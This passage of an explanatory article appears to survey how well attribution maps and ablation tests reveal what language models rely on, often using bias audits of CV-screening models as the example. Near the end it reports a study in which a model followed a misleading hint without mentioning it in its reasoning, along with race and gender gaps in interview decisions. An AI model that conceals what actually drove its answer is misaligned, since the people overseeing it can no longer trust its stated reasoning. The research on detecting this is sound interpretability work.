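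They added the cue to images that each model had put in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did. The known answer therefore comes from an ablation test in reverse, which adds a cue instead of removing it.

The maps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they often did so when the model ignored it, too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On the dog pictures, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for models that didn't. The scores for bone age were 0.67 and 0.46. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

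To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the tag, they also made maps of ordinary images without it. They concluded that these maps didn't reveal the defect, but their results only partly support this. For bone age, maps from defective and normal models did differ. Their similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. However, a user rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the cue.

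Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model. The median rating for a defective model was 4 without an explanation. With gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had told participants about possible false cues. The maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for participants who knew about possible false cues and used TCAV, a tool that measures the effect of a concept chosen beforehand.

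*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Both studies concern explanations in general more than language models, but with text too, a map clearly can't highlight a cue that is missing from the CVs an auditor examines.

### Scrambling the model

An easier check doesn't require a planted cue. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers, starting at the output layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained models on shuffled labels. If a map stays the same after either change, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

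When the model's weights were random, plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input kept the object's visible outline, but so many scores changed sign that the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores quickly fell to about zero.

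Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so their maps could be similar and both be correct. When they trained a model to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed from those of a random network.

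*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise do very well on the randomisation check, because any two of them barely resemble each other. It also found that Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients in occlusion tests despite doing worse on the check. This is partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, a faithful map should give that part no weight both before and after the randomisation.

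The check gives different results on text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied it to a BERT classifier of film reviews. After randomisation, the median similarity between the old and new maps from integrated gradients was close to zero. In images, the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which copies the shape of the object into the map. In text, it sums the products over each token's embedding, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. The experiments used few examples, but they suggest that integrated gradients passes the check easily on text, so passing is weak evidence that a high score for "she" is correct.

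### A secret message in a long prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, put the known answer in the prompt instead of the training data, which makes the test possible for large language models. They hid a sentence containing a password, "Yin", in an unrelated essay and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they mapped its answer and calculated

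hit ratio = (scores of the system prompt, secret message and question) / (scores of all tokens).

The system prompt is the set of general instructions at the start. They tested Llama-2-7B with prompts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with prompts of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The table gives hit ratios in percent for Mistral. The last column is calculated from the others.

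| Prompt length | Equal score for every token | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO | AT2 relative to equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.20 | 10.22 | 20.43 | 45.34 | 2.8 times |
| 3,000 | 2.40 | 3.23 | 14.41 | 27.77 | 6.0 times |
| 5,000 | 1.44 | 2.41 | 10.03 | 18.92 | 7.0 times |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 5.59 | 15.43 | 7.8 times |

ABO, their own method, adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and searches for the biases that make the answer most likely. A penalty keeps most of the biases small, which directly helps ABO's hit ratio.

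Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse in long prompts, because more than 90 percent of the score goes to irrelevant text. AT2's results support a milder conclusion. Its hit ratio fell by almost three quarters between the prompt of 1,000 tokens and the prompt of 10,000, but it separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer one. The column for equal scores implies that about 72 tokens were relevant. In the longer prompt, AT2 gave each of these 0.078 percent of the total on average and each irrelevant token 0.0095 percent, a ratio of about eight to one. In the shorter prompt, the ratio was only about three to one. The gradient norm didn't collapse either, but it did poorly, staying below twice the level of equal scores at every length.

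The hit ratio also ignores how the tokens rank by score. If "Yin" gets 5 percent of the total and each irrelevant token gets 0.0095 percent, the hit ratio is below 6 percent, although "Yin" scores more than 500 times as high as any irrelevant token. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the 90 percent of tokens with the lowest scores from long texts and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the texts. The model got 56.0 percent right with AT2's ranking, 41.0 percent with the gradient norm's and 3.6 percent with the naive ranking. The AT2 and gradient-norm rankings were therefore quite informative. *TracLLM* (2025) judges its method by whether it locates the planted statements, and reports that it can do so effectively with a context length of 10,000.

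Some of the misplaced scores are not tiny, however. The AT2 map that Zhang and colleagues print for a 1,000-token prompt has noticeable colour on punctuation and common words in the essay. The hit ratio can also be too high, because it counts every score on the system prompt as correct. A map that highlighted only "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would have a hit ratio of 100 percent without highlighting the password.

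The test also assumes that the essay has no influence on the answer. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) notes that the filler in the original tests of this kind could not be confused with the hidden message, so the essay probably doesn't affect which password the model chooses. It might still affect how confident the model is, because the filler determines where the message sits, and language models tend to neglect the middle of a long prompt. Deleting the essay's sentences one at a time and recording the probability of "Yin" would test the assumption directly.

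### Favourite positions and punctuation marks

The scores on commas and common words could come from the attribution method or from the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) investigated this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training models on data with nothing to learn: random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version, ten times on each of three such datasets. Accuracy was at chance, so an unbiased method should have given each position its top score about equally often.

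The Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the departure from an even spread. For BERT, the plain gradient scored 0.39 to 0.53 across the three datasets, and integrated gradients scored 0.11 to 0.23. On ModernBERT, when the sequences contained only full stops and commas, the gradient scored 0.66, with a strong bias towards the start of the text. Integrated gradients was more even about position but picked full stops more often than commas. When each sequence contained the same set of different punctuation marks in random order, the gradient's position bias almost vanished on ModernBERT (0.05), but it had a strong bias towards certain marks (0.56).

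These preferences aren't necessarily errors of the methods. A model trained on random labels still computes something from its input and could happen to be more sensitive to the first token. The six methods disagreed about the same models, which suggests that the preferences come partly from the methods, but the methods also measure different things. Every map also has a top-scored token, even if all its scores are negligible. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calculated for that one token, were close to zero for all six methods and didn't identify the gradient as the most biased.

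If a map gives a high score to the name at the top of a CV, an auditor can move the name to the end and make the map again. If the high score stays at the top instead of moving with the name, it is probably due to position.

### Which cues maps find

Maps did best when the cue was a single token in the text that decided the output. They did worse when the evidence was the absence of something. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. When Kamp and colleagues trained models to recognise texts about causes and effects, the methods gave more of their top scores to punctuation and function words in texts without any causal statement. A model that marks an applicant down for leaving out military service would also be hard to detect with a map, because there is no word to highlight.

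Cues without a clear location are also hard to find in a map. In maps of images, a model's reliance on a blurred background was hard to see. The closest equivalent in a CV is probably writing style, which is spread over the whole text. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. In their experiments, precision mostly fell as texts got longer, even for cues made of particular tokens.

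Most planted cues were also much stronger than the effects auditors look for. Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts determined the label almost perfectly, whereas changing the applicant's name altered just over 5 percent of GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions in Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment. A method that misses planted cues is unlikely to detect such a small effect, and even one that finds them may miss it. Zhou and colleagues recommend trying a method on models that are certain to use a known feature before applying it to the model of interest. For an audit, the planted feature should be about as weak and as redundant as the suspected one.

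## Are maps of a model's internal parts any more reliable?

Maps of the input have trouble with cues that aren't particular words, such as writing style or something missing from a CV, but some part of the model may still carry that information. Researchers therefore also map internal parts, mainly these:

- Attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.
- Neurons, which are individual numbers in the calculation that each layer carries out at every position after attention.
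- Sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's internal activity. Researchers find them by training a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. The directions often match recognisable concepts.

An ablation test on one of these parts leaves the text intact, so it avoids sentences with missing words. But someone also has to work out what the part does. An auditor knows what the word "she" means, but can't learn anything from a high score for neuron 8077 in layer 31 until someone has studied that neuron.

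### Attribution patching

The standard ablation test for internal parts is activation patching. Suppose we run a screening model on a CV with "he" and on the same CV with "she". We then run it on the "he" version again, but replace one internal value with its value from the "she" run. If n is the value in the "he" run, n′ is the value in the "she" run, and f is the output as a function of that value, the effect of the patch is

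I = f(n′) − f(n).

Testing each part at each position takes a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives

f(n′) = f(n) + (n′ − n) · ∇f(n) + terms in the square and higher powers of (n′ − n),

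where ∇f(n) is the gradient in the "he" run. Dropping the higher terms and subtracting f(n) leaves the first-order estimate

Î = (n′ − n) · ∇f(n).

A forward pass on each text gives every n and n′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the "she" run as the baseline. It is exact if the output changes linearly between n and n′. Kramár and colleagues identify two common situations in which it misses an important part of the model.

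The first is saturation in attention. A head calculates its attention weights by matching a "query" from one position with "keys" from others, and a weight that is already close to 1 barely responds to small changes in the match. For example, suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, so that its weight on "he" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures the match. If s is 8 in the first run and 0 in the second, the patch lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the gradient at s = 8 is only 0.0003, so the estimated drop is 0.003 instead of 0.5. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, fixes this. Doing so for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

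The other problem is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 11 percent makes it −9.99 and the total 0.01, so the neuron appears not to matter. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking the part that passes through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect makes the direct effect visible. The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. It can presumably overrate parts whose effects really cancel, but patching the top-scored parts afterwards would reveal this.

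They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly using single pairs of prompts, such as one asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. On the largest model, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large true effects, and the attention repair corrected most of these false negatives. The cancellation repair greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that the plain method had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its explanation must be somewhat different. The remaining false negatives were a small minority, and even plain attribution patching found the important parts with less computation than every alternative they tried.

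This is good evidence that attribution patching can produce a shortlist of parts to test, but not that its scores have the right size. Kramár and colleagues assessed only the ranking and assumed that users would patch the top-scored parts to measure their effects. They didn't count false positives. For the low-scored parts, they suggest patching them in random groups and calculating a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the map could have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of different parts roughly add up, so it is least reliable where parts are redundant.

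### Do scores for sparse autoencoder features predict their effects?

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared maps of sparse autoencoder features with interventions on those features. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one of its layers. The texts were one-sentence film reviews.

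They first trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. A linear probe got 76.1 percent of reviews right, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features got 73.5 percent. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probes' outputs. To measure the true effects, they increased each of the 116 features in GPT-2 at the last token and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

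On the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects much less well. Asterisks mark correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
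| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural-network probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |

The three methods share a row for the linear probe because they are mathematically identical for that probe. None of the significant correlations for the neural-network probe remained significant when Xie and Al-Moubayed increased the features at every token instead of only the last.

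The attribution methods are not necessarily to blame for all of this, because the maps explain the probes, whereas the interventions change GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 writes next. A map that gives this feature a high score is still faithful to the probe.

The other reason is that the scores in the table can't predict direction. They are averages over 2,000 reviews, with 100 other reviews as the baseline. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 reviews and in the 100. Both groups are random samples of the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.30 in the 2,000 reviews scores +0.04 if its baseline mean is 0.28, but −0.04 if that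 mean is 0.32. The probe's weights don't depend on the baseline, and they did predict direction.

Scores for individual reviews avoid the averaging problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated features one at a time in 100 reviews and compared each effect with the feature's SHAP score for the same review. Among the features active in a review, the average correlation was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural network. These correlations are also weak, so the main finding doesn't depend only on averaged scores.

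In another experiment, they changed the sentiment of sentences by either deleting the only sentiment word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the features whose activity had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outscores an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletions.

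Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because they read the features at the last token, and an inserted word was always next to the end of the sentence while a deleted word could be anywhere. Deleting the clauses they had just added would distinguish between these explanations. Still, the result resembles the difficulty of detecting reliance on a missing watermark with image attribution maps. An auditor shouldn't expect an internal map to reveal that a model penalises an applicant for something the CV doesn't mention.

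The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task, but that is enough to show that attribution methods can agree with one another and still predict the effects of interventions poorly. Agreement among three maps therefore should not count as three pieces of evidence. The study doesn't show how large the correlations would be in a current model. They could easily be higher if the maps explained the model's own output instead of a probe's, and nobody should treat 0.28 as typical of sparse autoencoder features.

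### Heads, neurons and features blamed for bias

Researchers have looked for the internal sources of social bias since at least 2020, when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues intervened on a language model's internal activity to find attention heads and neurons involved in gender bias. Later researchers have tried to remove bias by ablating the parts that a map identifies, which also confirms the map if it works.

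*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested one such method, DiffHeads, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if the model chose a group and fair if it declined to choose. DiffHeads scores every attention head separately on the fair and unfair answers, then ablates the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones. The original description of the scoring formula can be read two ways, so Alam tried both and got two sets of ten heads for each model.

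Qwen gave unfair answers to 76.2 percent of 80 new questions. Ablating one set raised this to 77.5 percent, and ablating the other raised it to 87.3 percent. For Llama, ablating one set raised the rate from 70.8 to 79.5 percent, and ablating the other lowered it to 58.2 percent. Alam excluded the 58.2 percent result because 25 of the 80 answers were too garbled or unclear to classify. Counting those 25 answers as fair would have lowered the rate to 40 percent and made damage to the model look like a large improvement in fairness.

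Ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers gave rates from 64 to 100 percent on Qwen and from 60 to 89 percent on Llama, excluding sets that broke the output. A researcher who tried only one random set could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the chosen heads, depending on the set. The experiment could detect an effect, though. When Alam instead ablated heads that scored highly only on the fair answers, 21 answers across the two models changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way.

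Alam also tested what the head scores measured. On Qwen, the map of "bias heads" had a correlation of −0.95 with a map of heads associated with long answers, which seemed to show that the heads responded to length. To check, Alam asked for short answers in one prompt and long answers in another. Among the short answers, length explained only 1 percent of the variation in the scores, so the correlation had been misleading. The scores rose with unfairness, but nearly every unfair answer named a group and nearly every fair one didn't, so the scores could just as well have reflected whether an answer named a group. Across all the prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variation.

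These results show that a head's place in such a ranking is poor evidence of what it does. They don't rule out that some heads carry bias, because Alam chose the heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and used compressed versions of the models.

The evidence for neurons is stronger, but it raises a different problem. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared stereotyped prompts, such as one asking the gender of "the nurturing person", with factual ones, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", where the next word should be "she". They used integrated gradients to find the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, then set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 percent. Setting 50 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing, so the neurons identified by the map did affect the stereotyped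 answers.

However, the same ablation lowered the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts from 91.5 to 79.9 percent. When Veloso and Schütze ablated 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped prompts, neither stereotyped nor factual answers changed much. The neurons that mattered therefore seem to contribute to both. If an auditor ablates "gender neurons" in a screening model and an applicant's score changes, the model may have been using a stereotype, or the ablation may have made it lose track of whom "she" refers to. Testing the model on ordinary sentences about women and men would help the auditor tell which happened.

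Shan and Mueller (2025) found in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that ablating features chosen by attribution reduced some stereotypes with little loss of recognition. They asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race, gender or education level to names and professions. They measured bias as the distance (KL divergence) between the model's answers for each profession and a reference. The reference was equal shares for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. They then ablated the 100 sparse autoencoder features with the highest attribution scores in each layer they edited.

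Ablating the features that mattered most for assigning races to names reduced race bias in professions by 34.2 percent, while the model's accuracy on the names fell only from 94.9 to 92.9 percent. Ablating the corresponding features for gender reduced bias by 6.1 percent and slightly improved accuracy. But ablating the features for education increased education bias by 75.5 percent, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Ablating features chosen by their correlation with the education labels instead reduced education bias by 30.7 percent.

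Whether the ablations reduced bias also depended on the format of the prompt. When the model had to write the race before the name or profession instead of after it, every ablation tested for race increased race bias. The top features for names responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, and didn't look like representations of race or gender. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formal language that the model associates with certain groups, which is possible, but ablating them may also have disrupted the task more generally.

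A control with random features would help decide between these explanations, but they didn't include one among the four selection methods they compared. In a separate pronoun test, they used sentences in which the correct answer contradicts a stereotype about an occupation. Ablating features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6 to 79.6 percent, and the other three selection methods raised it to between 78 and 79 percent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing features by attribution.

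### Zero, average or a value from another text

The result of an internal ablation also depends on what replaces the original value. Zero ablation sets a neuron to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Veloso and Schütze applied both to the same 50 neurons in Llama. The table gives the average probabilities, in percent, of three possible answers to stereotyped prompts.

| Ablation | Stereotyped answer | Opposite gender | Neutral answer ("they" or "person") |
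|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Zero | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Mean | 61.5 | 31.2 | 7.3 |

Zero ablation reduced the stereotyped answer by 20.6 percentage points, over three times as much as mean ablation. One method made the opposite gender more likely and the other made it less likely. An auditor who used only one method would have found that these neurons have a large effect on stereotypes with zero ablation, or a modest effect with mean ablation.

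Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful way to understand such differences. Let a be a neuron's value on one text and a′ its value on a matched text with the opposite answer. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two texts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other text.

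Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a CV with "he" and 1 on the same CV with "she", and its average over all CVs is 2. On a dose scale where the "he" value is 1 and the "she" value is −1, mean ablation of the "he" version gives 0, which removes the signal. Zero ablation gives −2, which goes past the "she" value. If the neuron's values on another CV are 3 and 2.8, mean ablation gives −9 and zero ablation gives −29, both far outside the range between the two versions. The same ablation can therefore be much more extreme on one CV than on another, relative to the difference between "he" and "she".

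Using the value from the matched text always gives a dose of −1. Activation patching between the two versions of the CV is therefore a better test of a claim about swapping "he" and "she" than setting neurons to zero or to their average. Many features have no natural opposite, however, and for these the auditor should try several replacements, as with words. The auditor should also check that the ablation took place. In an early run of Alam's experiment, a software fault stopped the code from ablating anything, and the result looked the same as a real finding of no effect.

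### When other parts compensate

Removing an important part often changes the output less than researchers expect, because other parts seem to compensate. This is known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it comes from effects already present in the intact model rather than from a response to damage. Some neurons counteract the important part, and they do so less when its signal fades.

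For example, suppose neuron A adds 10 to the logit for an interview when the applicant is a man, and neuron B takes A's signal as input and subtracts 4. Removing A's signal also removes B's subtraction, so the logit falls by 6. Someone who expected a fall of 10 would conclude that B had compensated for part of the loss, although the way B responds to its input had not changed. The 6 correctly measures the effect of removing A, but it understates A's direct effect on the logit.

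The evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured the contributions of 81 other directions in later layers. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The linear fits also predicted the results at intermediate steps fairly well. If a part had switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then jumped. The experiment covers one task, and the researchers picked directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so other behaviour may work differently.

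Heads can also be true backups for each other. If one head picks up gender from the applicant's name and another from "he", the two can be redundant in the same way as the cues in the either-cue model. Patching either head alone would then have no effect, so attribution patching would give both a score of zero even if it estimated that effect perfectly. The auditor would have to patch both heads together or swap every gender marker in the CV, which doesn't require knowing that either head exists.

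## What changes when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers?

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, often several pages long, before they answer. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. When a model screens a CV, for example, a word in the CV can affect the decision directly or by changing the reasoning. An attribution map from the answer to the prompt usually covers only the direct effect, so it can give almost no weight to a word that shaped the reasoning.

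### Fixed and regenerated reasoning

Suppose a screening model reads a woman's CV and writes: "This candidate has mostly supported other people's projects. The job needs a leader. The answer is no." The model gives the final "no" a probability of 0.98. If an auditor replaces "She" with "He" in the CV but keeps the written reasoning, the probability falls only to 0.97, because the reasoning already strongly implies "no". The auditor then has the model write new reasoning 200 times for each version of the CV. The model rejects the "She" version in 60 percent of the runs and the "He" version in 45 percent. The swap therefore has an effect of 15 percentage points when the model regenerates its reasoning, compared with 1 point when the reasoning is fixed.

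Write P for the CV with "She", P′ for the CV with "He", and C for a piece of reasoning. The overall probability of a rejection is an average over everything the model might write, so the effect of the swap splits into two sums over C:

p(no | P) − p(no | P′) = Σ p(C | P) × [p(no | P, C) − p(no | P′, C)] + Σ [p(C | P) − p(C | P′)] × p(no | P′, C).

The first sum is the average effect with the reasoning fixed, and the second is the effect of writing different reasoning. Ablating the prompt while keeping one piece of reasoning, C, measures the first square bracket only for that C and omits the second sum.

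Regenerating the reasoning is the right test for a claim about how a model treats applicants, since the model would have written new reasoning for a man. However, it adds sampling noise. With 200 runs per version, the 95 percent interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 5 to 25 points. Measuring a gap to within 1 point takes about 19,000 runs per version when the rejection rate is near 50 percent, although these runs can be spread across many CVs. Making the model always choose the most probable token removes the noise, but then the auditor tests only one line of reasoning per CV.

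Another option is to keep the reasoning fixed but explain the probability of the whole response instead of only the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a stored response, measures how much the total falls when it masks the prompt's words, and divides the fall among those words. In the example, "He" might make the sentence about supporting other people's projects half as probable, which would lower the total by 0.69. A map of the whole response could therefore show that the pronoun shaped the reasoning. But it can't show what the model would have written instead, which might have been another reason to say no.

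On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven attribution methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The test masked the tokens each method scored highest, then rescored the same response. Because the test keeps the reasoning fixed, its results support using the maps to explain a given response, but not to predict how often a decision would change.

### Tracing the answer back through the reasoning

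*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reports that existing attribution tools tend to credit a model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input. One remedy is to find which parts of the reasoning affected the answer, then which parts of the prompt affected that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does this with a method called CAGE, which works with most existing attribution methods. CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model wrote. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds the products together.

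Suppose the answer gets 0.01 of its influence from "She", 0.09 from the rest of the CV and 0.90 from one sentence of reasoning. That sentence gets 0.20 from "She" and 0.80 from the rest of the CV. The total for "She" is then

0.01 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.19,

and the rest of the CV gets 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.81. A map of direct influence would have given "She" only 0.01. For longer reasoning, if A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the table of total influences is A(I − A)⁻¹, which equals A + A² + A³ and so on.

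One test of CAGE used arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the scores was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Across five attribution methods and four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. The gains depended heavily on the underlying method. On Qwen 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.230 to 0.425 for scores from sentence ablations but stayed at 0.58 for integrated gradients. Coverage is also higher when scores are spread evenly, which is reasonable for a sum that needs every number but probably not for a CV.

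CAGE also beat direct influence in all 40 deletion tests on the same problems, by 16 percent on average. These tests kept the original output fixed, so they don't show what the model would have written without the deleted sentences.

Multiplying influences can also give a word credit it doesn't deserve. Suppose the model writes "She managed payroll for 200 people" and approves the applicant because of the payroll experience. The sentence takes its pronoun from "She" in the CV, and the answer relies on the sentence's information about payroll. CAGE would multiply the two influences and give "She" part of the credit for the approval, although changing the pronoun in the CV might change only the pronoun in the reasoning. A high score for "She" is therefore only a reason to run a swap test in which the model writes its reasoning again.

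Discarding negative scores also loses information. The researchers tried keeping them and skipping the rescaling, but in one example the scores grew out of control and changed sign from step to step, and key prompt sentences lost their influence.

### Resampling single sentences

An auditor may also want to know which part of the reasoning decided the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 20 responses to hard mathematics questions, averaging 144 sentences each. At each sentence, they went back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared their final answers with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is the KL divergence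 between the two distributions of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL[p(answer | Sᵢ replaced by a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ kept)].

An older test, which takes less compute than resampling, interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations mattered most in that test, whereas resampling gave the most importance to sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. Resampling showed a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. The forced answers didn't show the jump because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

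Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed, hid one sentence from the model's attention, and measured how the probabilities of later sentences changed. The rank correlation with the effects found by resampling averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is too low for an auditor to use one test in place of the other.

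Resampling an average response this way takes up to about 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far less computation. It removes each sentence once from a fixed response and measures the change in the probability of every later sentence, which takes 154 forward passes for 144 sentences of reasoning and a 10-sentence prompt. In tests on four models, it predicted the effects of altering fixed responses better than hiding sentences from attention did. The researchers present it as an explanation of one specific response and leave the distribution of possible responses to resampling.

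Even resampling can understate a sentence's importance, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They also found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other responses mostly had little effect on decisions, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. The result depends on the replacement, as it does when ablating a prompt.

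Macar and colleagues applied these ideas to hidden influences. They gave the same 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 responses that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, so an auditor looking for a single sentence that revealed its influence would not have found one.

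They found something similar in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. For eight résumés, the researchers grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning, such as remarks that the applicant was overqualified. On average, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white men. If that is right, a test that holds the reasoning fixed would miss most of the gap.

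The figure is a rough estimate from a regression, not from resampling, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The researchers chose these résumés because the model's decisions on them varied from run to run. The reasoning may have less influence on decisions that are nearly always the same.

### A suggestion that the models seldom mention

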